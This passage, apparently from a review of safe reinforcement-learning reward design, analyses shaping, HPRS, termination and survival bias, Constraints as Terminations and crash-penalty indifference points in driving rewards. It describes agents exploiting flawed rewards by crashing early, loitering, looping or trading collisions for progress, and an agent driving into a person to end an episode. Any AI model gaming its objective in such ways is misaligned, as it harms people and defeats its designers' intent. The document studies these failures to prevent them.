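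Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates already include the potential. This fits the experiments by Müller and Kudenko described earlier, where even the ideal potential failed when the initial estimates were badly chosen.

A potential can also depend on the monitor's state. If "parcel collected" has potential 5 and all other states have 0, then without discounting the warehouse robot receives 5 at the pick-up point and 10 − 5 = 5 at the shelf. The total is unchanged, but the robot gets its first reward sooner. If it touches a person after collecting the parcel, the potential returns to 0 and the robot loses the 5. The designers have to apply this deduction even though the violation determines the rest of the reward. Otherwise the robot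 keeps 5 for a failed delivery and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Ranking the requirements

*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) combines formal requirements with hierarchical potential-based reward shaping. Designers sort the requirements into safety, target and comfort, with exactly one target, and the program derives the reward from this ranking without hand-tuned weights. The main example is a car on a walled track, with one safety requirement (never hit the walls), one target (complete a lap) and five comfort requirements on position, speed and steering.

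Each requirement receives a score r between 0 and 1 in every state. Safety scores are either 0 or 1, and the others are graded. The potential multiplies each score by the scores of all higher-ranked requirements and adds the results:

$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi} r(\varphi,s) \prod_{\varphi' \text{ ranked above } \varphi} r(\varphi',s)$$

A car that has hit a wall has potential 0, because the safety score multiplies every other term. A car halfway round the track in full comfort has potential 1 + 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 4, and at the end of a perfect lap it has potential 7. The reward for a step is the change in potential, plus 1 if the car has reached its target.

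The potential does not strictly enforce the ranking, because five comfort requirements can together outweigh the target. A finished lap with the worst possible comfort scores has a potential of 2, which is lower than the potential of half a lap in full comfort. Safety does dominate the potential in this example, since any state without a collision scores at least 1.

Berducci and colleagues use the shaping theorem to prove that the added terms leave the optimal policy unchanged. But the ranking exists only in those terms. Without them the reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 for everything else, so a crash is no worse than running out of time. A policy that completes 91% of its laps and crashes on the rest would score higher than one that completes 90% and never crashes. If the theorem applies, the ranking can speed up learning but cannot change which of these two policies scores higher.

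As printed, however, the formula does not meet the theorem's conditions, because nothing sets the potential to zero when an episode ends, so the car's final potential stays in the return. Suppose all driving is comfortable and the policy that never crashes runs out of time halfway round on its failed laps. Ignoring discounting and the starting potential, which is the same for both policies, the policy that crashes averages 0.91 × 8 = 7.28. The policy that never crashes averages 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6 and now scores higher. The formula gives safety weight because it departs from the theorem. The proof also assumes no discounting, but the reported settings for four of the tasks include γ = 0.99.

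Berducci and Grosu's 2022 version of the method avoids the difficulty with safety by giving each safety requirement a separate cost with its own limit and applying the potential only to the target and comfort requirements.

### How well the ranking worked

Berducci and colleagues tested HPRS on eight simulated tasks. They trained ten agents per task with each reward and ran every agent for 50 episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes that were safe, then the percentage that were safe and reached the target. "Equal weights" is a plain sum of the requirement scores. TLTL is an older method that computes a single graded value for the whole specification at the end of an episode.

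| Task | Hand-written reward | Equal weights | TLTL | HPRS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole with obstacle | 87 / 78 | 94 / 90 | 31 / 0 | 92 / 87 |
| Lunar lander with obstacle | 98 / 72 | 91 / 91 | 92 / 0 | 91 / 91 |
| Two-legged walker, flat ground | 99 / 99 | 40 / 40 | 96 / 45 | 96 / 96 |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 84 / 29 | 7 / 3 | 98 / 0 | 85 / 85 |
| Driving a lap | 74 / 74 | 99 / 69 | 38 / 32 | 97 / 73 |
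| Following another car | 97 / 97 | 74 / 73 | 94 / 12 | 100 / 99 |
| Four-legged robot | 96 / 96 | 85 / 73 | 97 / 0 | 90 / 90 |
| Humanoid robot | 99 / 99 | 88 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 99 / 74 |

HPRS was the most consistent of the automatic methods. Weighting the requirements equally worked about as well on the first two tasks but very poorly on the walkers. TLTL produced the safest agents on rough ground, but none of them reached the target. The TLTL reward is the minimum value over all requirements, so progress on the others doesn't raise the reward while the lowest one stays the same.

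Compared with agents trained on hand-written rewards, HPRS agents were safer on four tasks, less safe on three and equally safe on one. Berducci and colleagues report that HPRS came within 5% of the best method on every task, but that figure is for a combined score that includes comfort. HPRS leads on that score for the humanoid, although its agents reached the target in only 74% of episodes, against 99%. HPRS puts safety first, but its agents still committed a safety violation in 15% of episodes on rough ground.

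The researchers also trained agents without the comfort terms. With the terms, the walker on flat ground kept its body at a comfortable angle 80% of the time instead of 33%, and the car's controls were smooth 70% of the time instead of 32%. But the car met another comfort requirement, staying above its minimum speed, only 48% of the time instead of 89%. If the shaping theorem applied in full, comfort terms could not change which policies are optimal. Training may have settled on more comfortable policies among several good ones, or the terms may have changed the objective as described above, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

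Berducci and colleagues then transferred two driving policies to one-tenth-scale F1TENTH cars. They had trained the policies in simulated copies of the laboratory's tracks, with random variation in steering, speed and sensor noise. One car completed a lap of a narrow 21-metre track, and another followed a lead vehicle at a comfortable distance. The researchers document these runs with pictures and a video but do not report the number of attempts or collisions, so the tests show that transfer is possible but not how reliable it is. They say that transfer still requires expertise and that their results extend to seven requirements at most.

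### Wrong formulas and goals that no one can learn

Even if a formula is translated correctly into a reward, the reward will be wrong if the formula does not mean what its writer intended. The formula ¬a U (a ∧ F b) holds in every run where the robot visits the pick-up point and is at the shelf then or later, whatever else the robot does, although the opening "not" makes it look like a prohibition. A designer who wants to keep the robot away from the shelf until it has a parcel needs a second formula, ¬b U a.

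The labels can also be wrong. Adalat and Belardinelli want the cart to stay at position 2, and grade this as its position divided by 2. The printed definition therefore gives position 2.3 a grade of 1.15, which is higher than the target's grade of 1, also the logic's maximum. Their yes-or-no label for "balanced" requires an angle of at most 0.209 but omits the absolute value, so a pole that has fallen to the negative side still counts as balanced. The software may differ from the printed text. Their theorem that the monitor computes the formula's value correctly holds either way, because it takes the labels as given.

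Other goals cannot be learned reliably even when the formula is right. One example is "eventually reach b" with no time limit, for a robot that must choose between two doors. Behind the left door it reaches b with a tiny probability ε at each step, and behind the right door it never does. However small ε is, a robot that takes the left door is certain to reach b in the long run. But if the robot trains for N steps and ε is far smaller than 1/N, it will almost certainly see no difference between the doors. Therefore, no amount of training fixed in advance can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every environment.

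A time limit of T steps removes this obstacle, since the left door then succeeds with probability at most Tε and choosing the wrong door makes little difference. Adalat and Belardinelli's finite runs and the timeouts in HPRS have this effect. Rare violations remain hard to rule out. If a robot completes N independent episodes without a contact, its designers can be 95% confident only that the probability of a contact per episode is below about 3/N. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 episodes without a contact.

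Language models that write rewards as program code, such as those in the Eureka system described earlier, do not start from a formula, so designers have no separate statement of the requirement to check the code against. Testing several candidate rewards and keeping the one whose agents succeed most often does not replace this check, because it can select a reward with a missing or reversed safety term unless the measure of success also counts violations.

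## What positive and negative rewards each teach

A designer can reward each safe step or penalise each unsafe one. The two schemes give the same ranking of policies if every episode has the same length, but not if the agent can influence when an episode ends.

### Crashing and loitering

Suppose a robot starts next to a wall, 30 steps from its goal. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −0.1 for each step and −1 for hitting the wall. The episode ends when it reaches the goal, hits the wall or has taken 100 steps. The designer intends these rewards to teach the robot to reach the goal quickly without crashing. But without discounting, the best policy is to crash immediately, because crashing on the first step gives a total reward of −1.1, while the trip to the goal gives 1 − 30 × 0.1 = −2.

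Suppose the designer responds by giving the robot a reward of 0.1 per step instead. The trip now yields a total reward of 4, but avoiding both the wall and the goal for 100 steps yields 10, so the robot loiters.

| Behaviour | Each step costs 0.1 | Each step pays 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive to the goal | −2 | 4 |
| Crash on the first step | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Loiter for 100 steps | −10 | 10 |

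If the robot can observe the time, it does better still by loitering for 70 steps and then driving to the goal, for a total of 11. A test that checked only whether the robot arrived would not detect the loitering.

Negative rewards can teach an agent to end the episode early to stop losing reward, while positive rewards can teach it to prolong the episode to collect more. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects termination bias and survival bias, respectively.

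Termination bias can stay hidden in a small test. With a step cost of 0.1, crashing beats the trip only if the goal is more than 21 steps away. A designer who tried this reward in a small room would see the robot drive straight to the goal, but in a larger building the same reward would teach it to hit the wall. (A crash penalty above 1.9 would fix the 30-step layout, though large penalties bring problems of their own.)

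Both biases arise because stopping earns zero, which is better than a future of negative rewards and worse than a future of positive ones. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) models death as a state with zero reward and shows that idealised agents, which plan over a whole class of possible environments, seek or avoid death depending on the sign of their rewards. The paper suggests that designers might use this as a tripwire against an agent that becomes too capable, but warns that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. For example, a warehouse robot with negative rewards might drive into somebody if that were the quickest way to end an episode.

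### Rewards with a built-in sign

These biases can also arise when a designer chooses a reward formula without considering its sign. GAIL, a popular method for learning from an expert's demonstrations (imitation learning), trains a classifier to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent, and computes the reward from D. Some implementations use −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and others use log D, which is always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov et al., 2018) points out that the positive formula had worked well in tasks where the agent needs a bonus for surviving. The negative formula suits tasks with a penalty for each step, but cannot represent a survival bonus.

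Jena and colleagues calculate when looping pays under the positive formula. They assume a perfect classifier that gives the agent a reward R for taking the expert's action and 0 for anything else. An agent one step from the goal can take that step and collect R. Or it can take a wrong step, which pays nothing, then a right one, which pays R and brings it back to where it was, and repeat this forever. The loop is worth

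$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

which exceeds R once γ is above about 0.618. With γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 50 times as much as finishing.

The negative formula can make an agent look as if it has learned from the expert when it has not. Jena and colleagues also trained agents with D fixed at 0.5, so every step gave the same reward, log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the demonstrations had no influence. In the simpler grid worlds, the agents still learned to complete the task, because only reaching the goal ended an episode early. In other grids, opening the wrong door or touching lava could also end an episode, and agents trained with the negative formula settled on poor policies. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

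*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests that isolate the two biases. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep going in the first and end the episode immediately in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+, so testing an implementation on only one of these tasks could have hidden its bias.

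The effect also appears with hand-written rewards. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, added constants to the rewards of standard robot tasks to make them always positive or always negative. On a double-pendulum balancing task, one algorithm scored 5,501 on average with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones. A second algorithm scored 8,662 and 36. On a reaching task, negative rewards worked better in one simulator and positive rewards in the other.

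Kobayashi attributes the failures to a bad estimate of the final state's value. If the simulation had continued, the fallen pendulum would have kept earning low rewards, so assuming a value of zero makes falling look better than it is. Kobayashi's method deliberately underestimates the value of an episode's final state. With negative rewards, this raised the second algorithm's score from 36 to 8,132. The method also underestimates successful endings, which Kobayashi accepts because the only effect is that the agent keeps looking for better ones. But if the episode really does end, zero is the correct value, and an agent that falls over is maximising the return its designer specified.

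### Accounting for the time after the end

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, chose the sign of their rewards based on what the end of an episode meant. In a simulated aircraft landing task, episodes generally ended in success, so they made all rewards negative to keep the agent from putting off landing. For two tasks of fixed length they used positive rewards, a choice they describe as arbitrary. The rule doesn't help with the robot by the wall, because its episodes can end in success or failure.

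A simple fix for that robot is to keep applying the step penalty after a crash. If the robot receives −0.1 on each of the 100 steps until it reaches the goal, crashing at once totals −1 − 10 = −11. Loitering totals −10 and the trip to the goal still totals −2, so the robot drives to the goal.

For imitation learning, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* adds a state that represents everything after the episode ends and learns a reward for it. Jena and colleagues object that this state is the same whether the agent reached the goal or touched lava. In their reimplementation, the method converged to poor policies in grids with bad endings. They propose the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that look like the expert's and negative for others. The wrong step in the loop now earns −R instead of 0, so looping is worth −R/(1 + γ), while finishing is worth R. Agents trained with this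 reward did much better in the grids with several endings.

The argument assumes that a good action is available and rewarded in every state. An agent that has strayed far from the demonstrations may face a long run of negative rewards before it gets back to positive ones. Ending the episode could then be its best option again.

### Paying for safety

Even when every episode has the same length, the sign of the rewards can affect how the agent explores. Suppose the agent starts by estimating every action at zero. If its first action earns a positive reward, that action looks better than all the untried ones, and the agent repeats it. If its first action earns a negative reward, the untried ones look better, so the agent tries them one by one, including the dangerous ones. The starting estimates matter as much as the rewards here, as they did in Müller and Kudenko's experiments with shaping.

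A bonus for each safe step therefore encourages an agent to stay with what has worked. It also causes loitering if episodes can vary in length, as in the example above. (People who train agents by hand tend to give more praise than criticism, which can push their agents the same way.)

Another option is to reward distance from the limit. The reward then falls as the agent gets close, before it violates anything, but a plain sum of distances is easy to exploit. Suppose the warehouse robot receives 0.1 per step for every metre between it and the nearest person. Ten steps at 5 metres earn 5, while nine steps at 6 metres and one step in contact with a person earn 5.4, so the robot scores higher by touching someone. The sixth metre also adds as much reward as the first, so the robot may do best by waiting at the far end of the building. Counting only the first metre of distance solves both problems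 in this example, since the two runs then earn 1 and 0.9 and extra distance adds nothing.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses a bonus that levels off inside the limit and turns into a penalty beyond it. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. If the bonus for staying away from the water is too large, the robot takes such a wide detour that it never reaches the rock.

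Their algorithm, IP3O, applies the bonus to the policy's overall cost rather than to each step. Let x be the policy's estimated cost minus the limit. Training minimises a loss that combines the task reward with a safety term η × CELU(x), where η is a weight and

$$\text{CELU}(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Beyond the limit, the safety term raises the loss in proportion to the excess. Inside the limit, the term is negative and lowers the loss, acting as a bonus. With α = 0.5, the bonus is 0.32η for a policy whose cost is 0.5 below the limit, 0.43η at 1 below, and almost exactly 0.5η at 5 below. A policy therefore gains from leaving a small margin but gains little more from widening it. The slope does not jump at the limit, which Hazra and colleagues expect to steady training. They attribute the instability of earlier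 methods to penalties that start abruptly there.

An agent can't collect this bonus repeatedly by loitering, because the bonus depends on the total cost and never exceeds ηα. Ending an episode early can still lower the total cost, so termination bias remains possible.

The bonus also reduces task performance somewhat. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that if η is large enough, the best policy under their loss is also the best policy within the limit. A simple case contradicts this. Suppose each extra unit of cost adds one unit of task reward, with η = 2 and α = 0.5, which meets the theorem's condition. The best permitted policy is exactly at the limit. But a policy 0.35 below the limit loses 0.35 of task reward and gains a bonus of 0.5, so it is better under IP3O's loss. The error is small and on the safe side, and the bonus is largely meant to keep policies slightly inside the limit.

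How much the bonus improves safety depends on α, which designers who adopt IP3O still have to tune. In tests on two simulated running robots with a speed limit, α = 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations. Raising it to 0.5 brought the violations under control, and raising it further made little difference. Hazra and colleagues used a different α for each of three groups of benchmark tasks. IP3O had the fewest violations overall in two groups and slightly more than the best method in the third, where α was 0.1.

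### Constraints as Terminations

Constraints as Terminations reduces an agent's future reward when the agent violates a limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues introduced the method in *CaT* (2024) and used it to teach the four-legged robot Solo-12 to cross difficult terrain. It requires only small changes to a standard training algorithm and adds no computational overhead.

At each step, the program measures how far each monitored quantity exceeds its limit and divides the excess by roughly the largest excess seen in training. It multiplies the result, capped at 1, by a maximum p chosen for that constraint. The largest of these products is δ, the probability that the agent's reward stops at this step. In practice, the program scales the rewards down instead of stopping them at random:

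$$G = \sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\,(1-\delta_1)(1-\delta_2)\cdots(1-\delta_t)\,r_t$$

Suppose a robot with a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second moves at 0.35, the largest excess so far is 0.2, and p = 0.25. Then δ = 0.25 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.125, so the robot loses an eighth of the reward for this step and an eighth of everything it earns later. A second step at the same speed raises the loss to 23% from that step on. Since only the worst violation counts, a robot that is already breaking one limit badly loses nothing extra by breaking another slightly.

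A violation removes a share of the agent's future reward, so the agent loses little from it when it has little left to gain. If the future reward is negative, the agent benefits from the violation. Suppose the designer in the first example replaces the crash penalty with a constraint that has p = 1. Crashing on the first step now gives a total reward of 0, while completing the trip still gives −2, so the robot has an even stronger incentive to crash.

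### Why violations make waste cheaper

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, identified a related problem in rewards that mix positive and negative terms. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk under lunar gravity and bring the hand of its arm to a target position and angle. Designers of such robots usually subtract a penalty for wasteful motion, such as high power or jerky commands. The reward at each step is then

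$$r = r^+ - \lambda\psi$$

where r⁺ is the task reward, ψ measures the waste and λ is its weight. Constraints as Terminations multiplies all of this by 1 − δ:

$$(1-\delta)\,r = (1-\delta)\,r^+ - (1-\delta)\,\lambda\psi$$

A violation therefore reduces the task reward, as intended, but it also reduces the penalty for wasteful motion by δλψ, and removes that penalty entirely if δ reaches 1. Violations and wasteful motion tend to occur together, because a joint's power is its torque times its speed, and the constraints limit both.

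Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues propose making every term non-negative by adding a weighted reward of exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale, instead of subtracting λψ. This reward is highest when there is no waste and falls towards zero as waste increases. A violation can then only reduce the return.

The table compares the two forms for a careful motion (ψ = 0.2) and a wasteful one (ψ = 1), with λ, μ and the weight of the positive term all set to 1.

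| δ | Penalty, careful | Penalty, wasteful | Positive form, careful | Positive form, wasteful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.20 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.75 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the wasteful robot breaks a limit, its term rises from −1 to −0.75 with the penalty but falls from 0.37 to 0.28 with the positive form. The positive form therefore ensures that a violation never raises the term by itself. But with either form, wasteful motion loses less reward relative to careful motion during a violation than at other times. The difference shrinks by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6 with the penalty and from 0.45 to 0.34 with the positive form, and disappears when δ = 1.

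The penalty form still discourages violations as long as the reward at each step stays positive. If r⁺ = 2 and λψ = 1, a violation with δ = 0.25 lowers the reward from 1 to 0.75. The incentive reverses when the penalty exceeds the task reward. With r⁺ = 0.5, the same violation raises the reward from −0.5 to −0.375. Adding a constant large enough to keep every reward positive would also prevent this.

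As a side effect, the exponential gives a robot less incentive to reduce its power when it is already working hard, whether or not it is breaking a limit. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues set μ to half the motors' nominal peak power, so going from zero to half power removes 63% of the maximum power reward, but going from half to full power removes only another 23%.

Positive terms also reward a robot that does nothing. With the published weights, a robot standing still collects the full rewards for low power and smooth commands, which total 1.15 per second. Holding its hand on the target earns at most 5 per second. The robot can't collect more by delaying, because every episode lasts ten seconds and reaching the target does not end it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues write that their rule transfers directly to other uses of Constraints as Terminations. But in a task that ends on success, making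 every reward positive would bring back survival bias, and the designer would have to reward the robot for the time it saved by finishing early.

### What the lunar experiments tested

The experiments compared a policy trained with all the constraints to three others. One had no soft constraints (those with p below 1), and the other two each lacked a single soft constraint. Because all the policies used non-negative rewards, the experiments show what the constraints contributed, but not whether the positive form works better than penalties. The support for that claim is algebraic. The new policy reached its targets more accurately than one from the team's earlier study, but the team had changed the reward, the constraints and the terrain between the studies.

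In 5,000 simulated episodes on easy terrain, the policy trained with all the constraints exceeded the knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% without soft constraints. It moved its leg joints too far from their normal positions 6.45% of the time, compared with 38.60%. It never broke a hard constraint (p = 1) by falling, touching the ground with anything but its feet, or landing too heavily. This gives 95% confidence that the chance of such an event is below about 0.06% per episode in this simulator and on this terrain. Nobody has yet tried the policy on a physical robot.

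The robot broke its speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.58% of the time, and 15.14% on the steepest hills tested for violations. Much of this happened because some targets were 2.5 metres away, which is as far as the robot can walk in ten seconds at the limit, so speeding often gained it more reward than it lost. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also started p at 5% and raised it to 25% during training, so that the robot would not learn to be too cautious.

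The paper describes this result as expected. A small violation produces a small δ, and the best policy will accept the violation whenever the gain is larger than the expected loss. The paper describes soft constraints as "strong behavioural preferences with a bounded enforcement pressure", not guarantees. For assurance, it suggests combining the learned policy with a certified safety filter that is separate from the reward.

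## A penalty as the price of a violation

A finite penalty determines how much task reward offsets a violation. Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 for every kilometre it drives and −10 for a collision, which ends the trip. A policy that averages 11 km before a collision has an expected return of 1, while a policy that keeps the car parked gets 0. The first policy ranks higher, although nobody would allow it on the road. The penalty produces this ranking even if the designers did not intend to permit collisions.

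### Indifference points

Knox and colleagues turn this into a test. They compare three outcomes: the car completes its trip, crashes halfway or stays parked. They then look for the probability of success p at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

This p is the indifference point. If the car's chance of success is higher, driving has the higher expected return. Rearranging gives the number of completed trips per crash:

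$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G(\text{idle}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{idle})}$$

Each crash also comes after half a trip of driving, so the distance per collision at the indifference point is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

On a 10 km trip, the car above earns 10 for success, 0 for idling and 5 − 10 = −5 for a crash halfway. That gives p = 1/3, or one completed trip for every two crashes, and (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km per collision. To require a million kilometres per collision, the designers would have to set the crash penalty at about 1,000,000. For comparison, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and 24,800 km per crash for San Francisco.

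### What the survey of driving rewards found

Knox and colleagues applied the test to published rewards in a survey that appeared in 2021 and, in its journal version, in 2023. They collected every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added a few from specialist driving venues. This gave them 19 papers, of which they examined 10 closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, so they wrote to the authors of the others. In one of the ten tasks a collision seemed to be impossible. For the other nine, they estimated these undiscounted returns:

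| Task | Stay parked | Crash halfway | Complete the trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| City driving, original reward of the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City driving, starting from human demonstrations | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | −3,711 | 174.8 | 549.6 |
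| City driving at a pre-set target speed | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Highway | 0 | 673.9 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |

(The survey prints −515.71 for the first crash, which is what a crash at zero speed would give. Its final result for that task matches −2,342.)

Seven of the nine reward functions give more total reward for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked. In six of those seven, crashing halfway yields almost half the reward of the full trip, so the penalty makes little difference. With the pre-set target speed, for example, a collision subtracts 1, which the car regains in a tenth of a second of good driving. The racing game has no collision penalty, and Knox and colleagues say that it should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

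The other two rewards rank the crash last, but their indifference points are 1.02 km per collision for the crowd and 0.11 km for the intersection. Knox and colleagues compared these with a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk 16 to 17-year-old drivers in the US, which they got by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even under the stricter reward, driving is worthwhile for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than theirs.

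The exact distances depend on assumptions. In the crowd task, the parked car loses 1 per second, and Knox and colleagues count this loss for only 120 seconds, although running out of time does not formally end the task. With a limit of one minute, the indifference point would rise to 3.2 km. With a limit of 40 minutes, parking would score below crashing. Whether crashing halfway scores higher than parking also depends on the length of the trip, because it does so whenever the distance per collision at the indifference point is less than half the trip. With the −10 penalty, crashing halfway scores lower than parking on a 10 km trip but higher on a 30 km trip, though the exchange rate is the same.

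In all nine tasks a completed trip scores best, so an agent that can avoid collisions without losing reward will do so even if the penalty is tiny. A bad indifference point therefore doesn't mean the trained car will crash on purpose. The size of the penalty relative to the reward for progress matters when greater safety means less progress, for instance when the agent decides how fast to pass a parked van that might hide a child.

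### The eight checks

The comparison with parking and the indifference point are the second and third of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward. Failing one of the first four shows a flaw, and failing one of the others is a warning:

1. The reward includes shaping with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same.
2. People agree that one run is better than another, but the reward ranks them the other way round.
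3. The indifference point implies more risk than people would accept.
4. The agent can learn a loophole.
5. The reward omits an outcome that matters.
6. Two terms count the same outcome.
7. The designers tuned the reward by trial and error to improve the agent's performance.
8. The published description of the problem is incomplete.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. One paper penalised every lane change, even one that would give a pedestrian more room. Of the ten papers examined closely, eight used shaping. None of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee, and only two acknowledged that they were using shaping.

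Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, which they attributed to the trial-and-error tuning used by all eight responding groups. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward before publishing it. A penalty that is a thousand times too small is harder to notice, because a car that crashes every few kilometres may look fine in a short test.

### Will a realistic penalty keep the car parked?

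An untrained agent crashes constantly. If each crash carries a penalty of 1,000,000, the agent does best by staying parked, so it gets no practice at driving. Knox and colleagues raise this objection themselves and say that such an agent would have correctly learned that its current policy is too dangerous to use.

They reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value. In the example with a reward of 1 per kilometre, driving earns more than parking if the agent's average number of kilometres between collisions exceeds the penalty. The designers could start with a penalty of 1, raise it to 10 once the agent averages well over 10 km between collisions, and continue up to 1,000,000. Knox and colleagues regard the lower penalties as temporary shaping. The true reward is part of the task, so it should not depend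 on how well the agent currently drives. A penalty low enough to make driving worthwhile for a beginner is far too low for a competent driver, so the designers would have to raise it anyway. The survey leaves testing this to future work.

Driving agents do sometimes learn to stay parked, though this can have causes other than a large penalty. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents whose reward contained only penalties converged to near-zero speed. Raising the penalty gradually would not have helped them, since parking is optimal at any penalty if progress earns no reward. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), the best of the compared agents collided in 38.8% of episodes in dense traffic. At that collision rate, any realistic penalty would make parking the best choice.

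Some designers now vary the penalty during training. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) multiplies its collision penalty by a factor that depends on how far training has progressed, which is close to what Knox and colleagues proposed. Simulators have also become fast enough to measure very low collision rates. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated 1.6 billion km of driving in a single training run, enough for about 1,600 collisions at a rate of one per million kilometres. (Very large penalties can still disrupt the learning itself.)

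### Should harm and progress share a scale?

Any car that drives has some chance of hitting somebody, so whoever sends it out has already accepted a risk of harm in exchange for progress. A numerical penalty at least makes that trade explicit. Knox and colleagues point out that human drivers make a similar judgement when they stay at home in severe weather. Their earlier-described proposal to express every outcome in money would base the penalty on what people are willing to pay to reduce a risk, instead of on whatever weight made the agent train well.

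With a penalty set in dollars, however, the acceptable risk depends on how much the trip is worth. Suppose a kilometre of travel is worth $1 and a death costs the $11.6 million quoted earlier. Driving then breaks even at one death per 11.6 million km. If passengers in more of a hurry value the same kilometre at $10, it breaks even at one death per 1.16 million km, so the car may kill ten times as many people per kilometre. An economist might defend that result, but a safety requirement of the form "at most one death per so many kilometres" rules it out, because the limit stays the same however valuable the trip is.

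Adding up gains and losses in money also ignores who bears them. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring the expected change in net profit across everyone affected, so a passenger's gain can cancel out a pedestrian's injury. They recognise that these people have different interests and that the weight each group deserves may vary from place to place.

Designers can train policies for many weightings and choose one later. This suits fuel costs, for instance, because petrol prices change. But somebody still has to choose the weights before the car drives, and Knox and colleagues say most of their checks apply to that choice too. A common scale seems reasonable for fuel, wear and lost time. For injuries, it may be mainly useful for auditing a reward, since the indifference point shows which trade-offs the reward permits, even if its designers never meant to weigh injuries against other outcomes.

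### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work trains driving agents by self-play, in which one neural network controls all the vehicles in simulated traffic and learns from their combined experience. In Gigaflow, the system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built, each vehicle draws its own reward weights at random and the network receives them as an input. Some vehicles drive cautiously and others tend to run red lights. The price of a collision thus becomes a setting that designers can change after training. With the settings chosen to prioritise safety, Gigaflow's vehicles averaged over 3 million km between incidents. (That was in simulation, where the same cautious policy drove all the other vehicles too, so the figure is not comparable with the one for human drivers.)

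*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also randomises the weights for each vehicle and fixes them when the policy is in use. *SPACeR* (2025) trained 22 separate policies with different weights, some of which rewarded collisions, to get a wide range of driving behaviour for an evaluation.

The range of weights used in training limits the penalty that designers can set afterwards. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their vehicles earn 0.25 at each waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit, which gives 3.6 per kilometre at 50 km/h. The penalty for a collision at that speed is at most 2.4, the setting they used in their tests. Ignoring some small per-step terms, the indifference point is therefore about 0.7 km per collision. Crashing halfway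 through a route of eight waypoints scores below staying parked, so the reward passes the second check, but it fails the third.

The exchange rate also affects individual manoeuvres. Sisask and colleagues penalise acceleration above 3 m/s² by up to 0.01 per step, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. If this applies to braking, an emergency stop from 50 km/h at the simulator's limit of 4 m/s² costs about 0.35. On these two terms alone, the stop is worthwhile only if it prevents at least a 15% chance of a collision. (The rewards a crashed vehicle misses later bring that figure down somewhat.)

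The vehicles responded to the size of the penalties. Sisask and colleagues found that 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of pairs would include such a vehicle by chance. The penalty for leaving the road had no further effect above a weight of 0.25, perhaps because the vehicles had little to gain by doing so.

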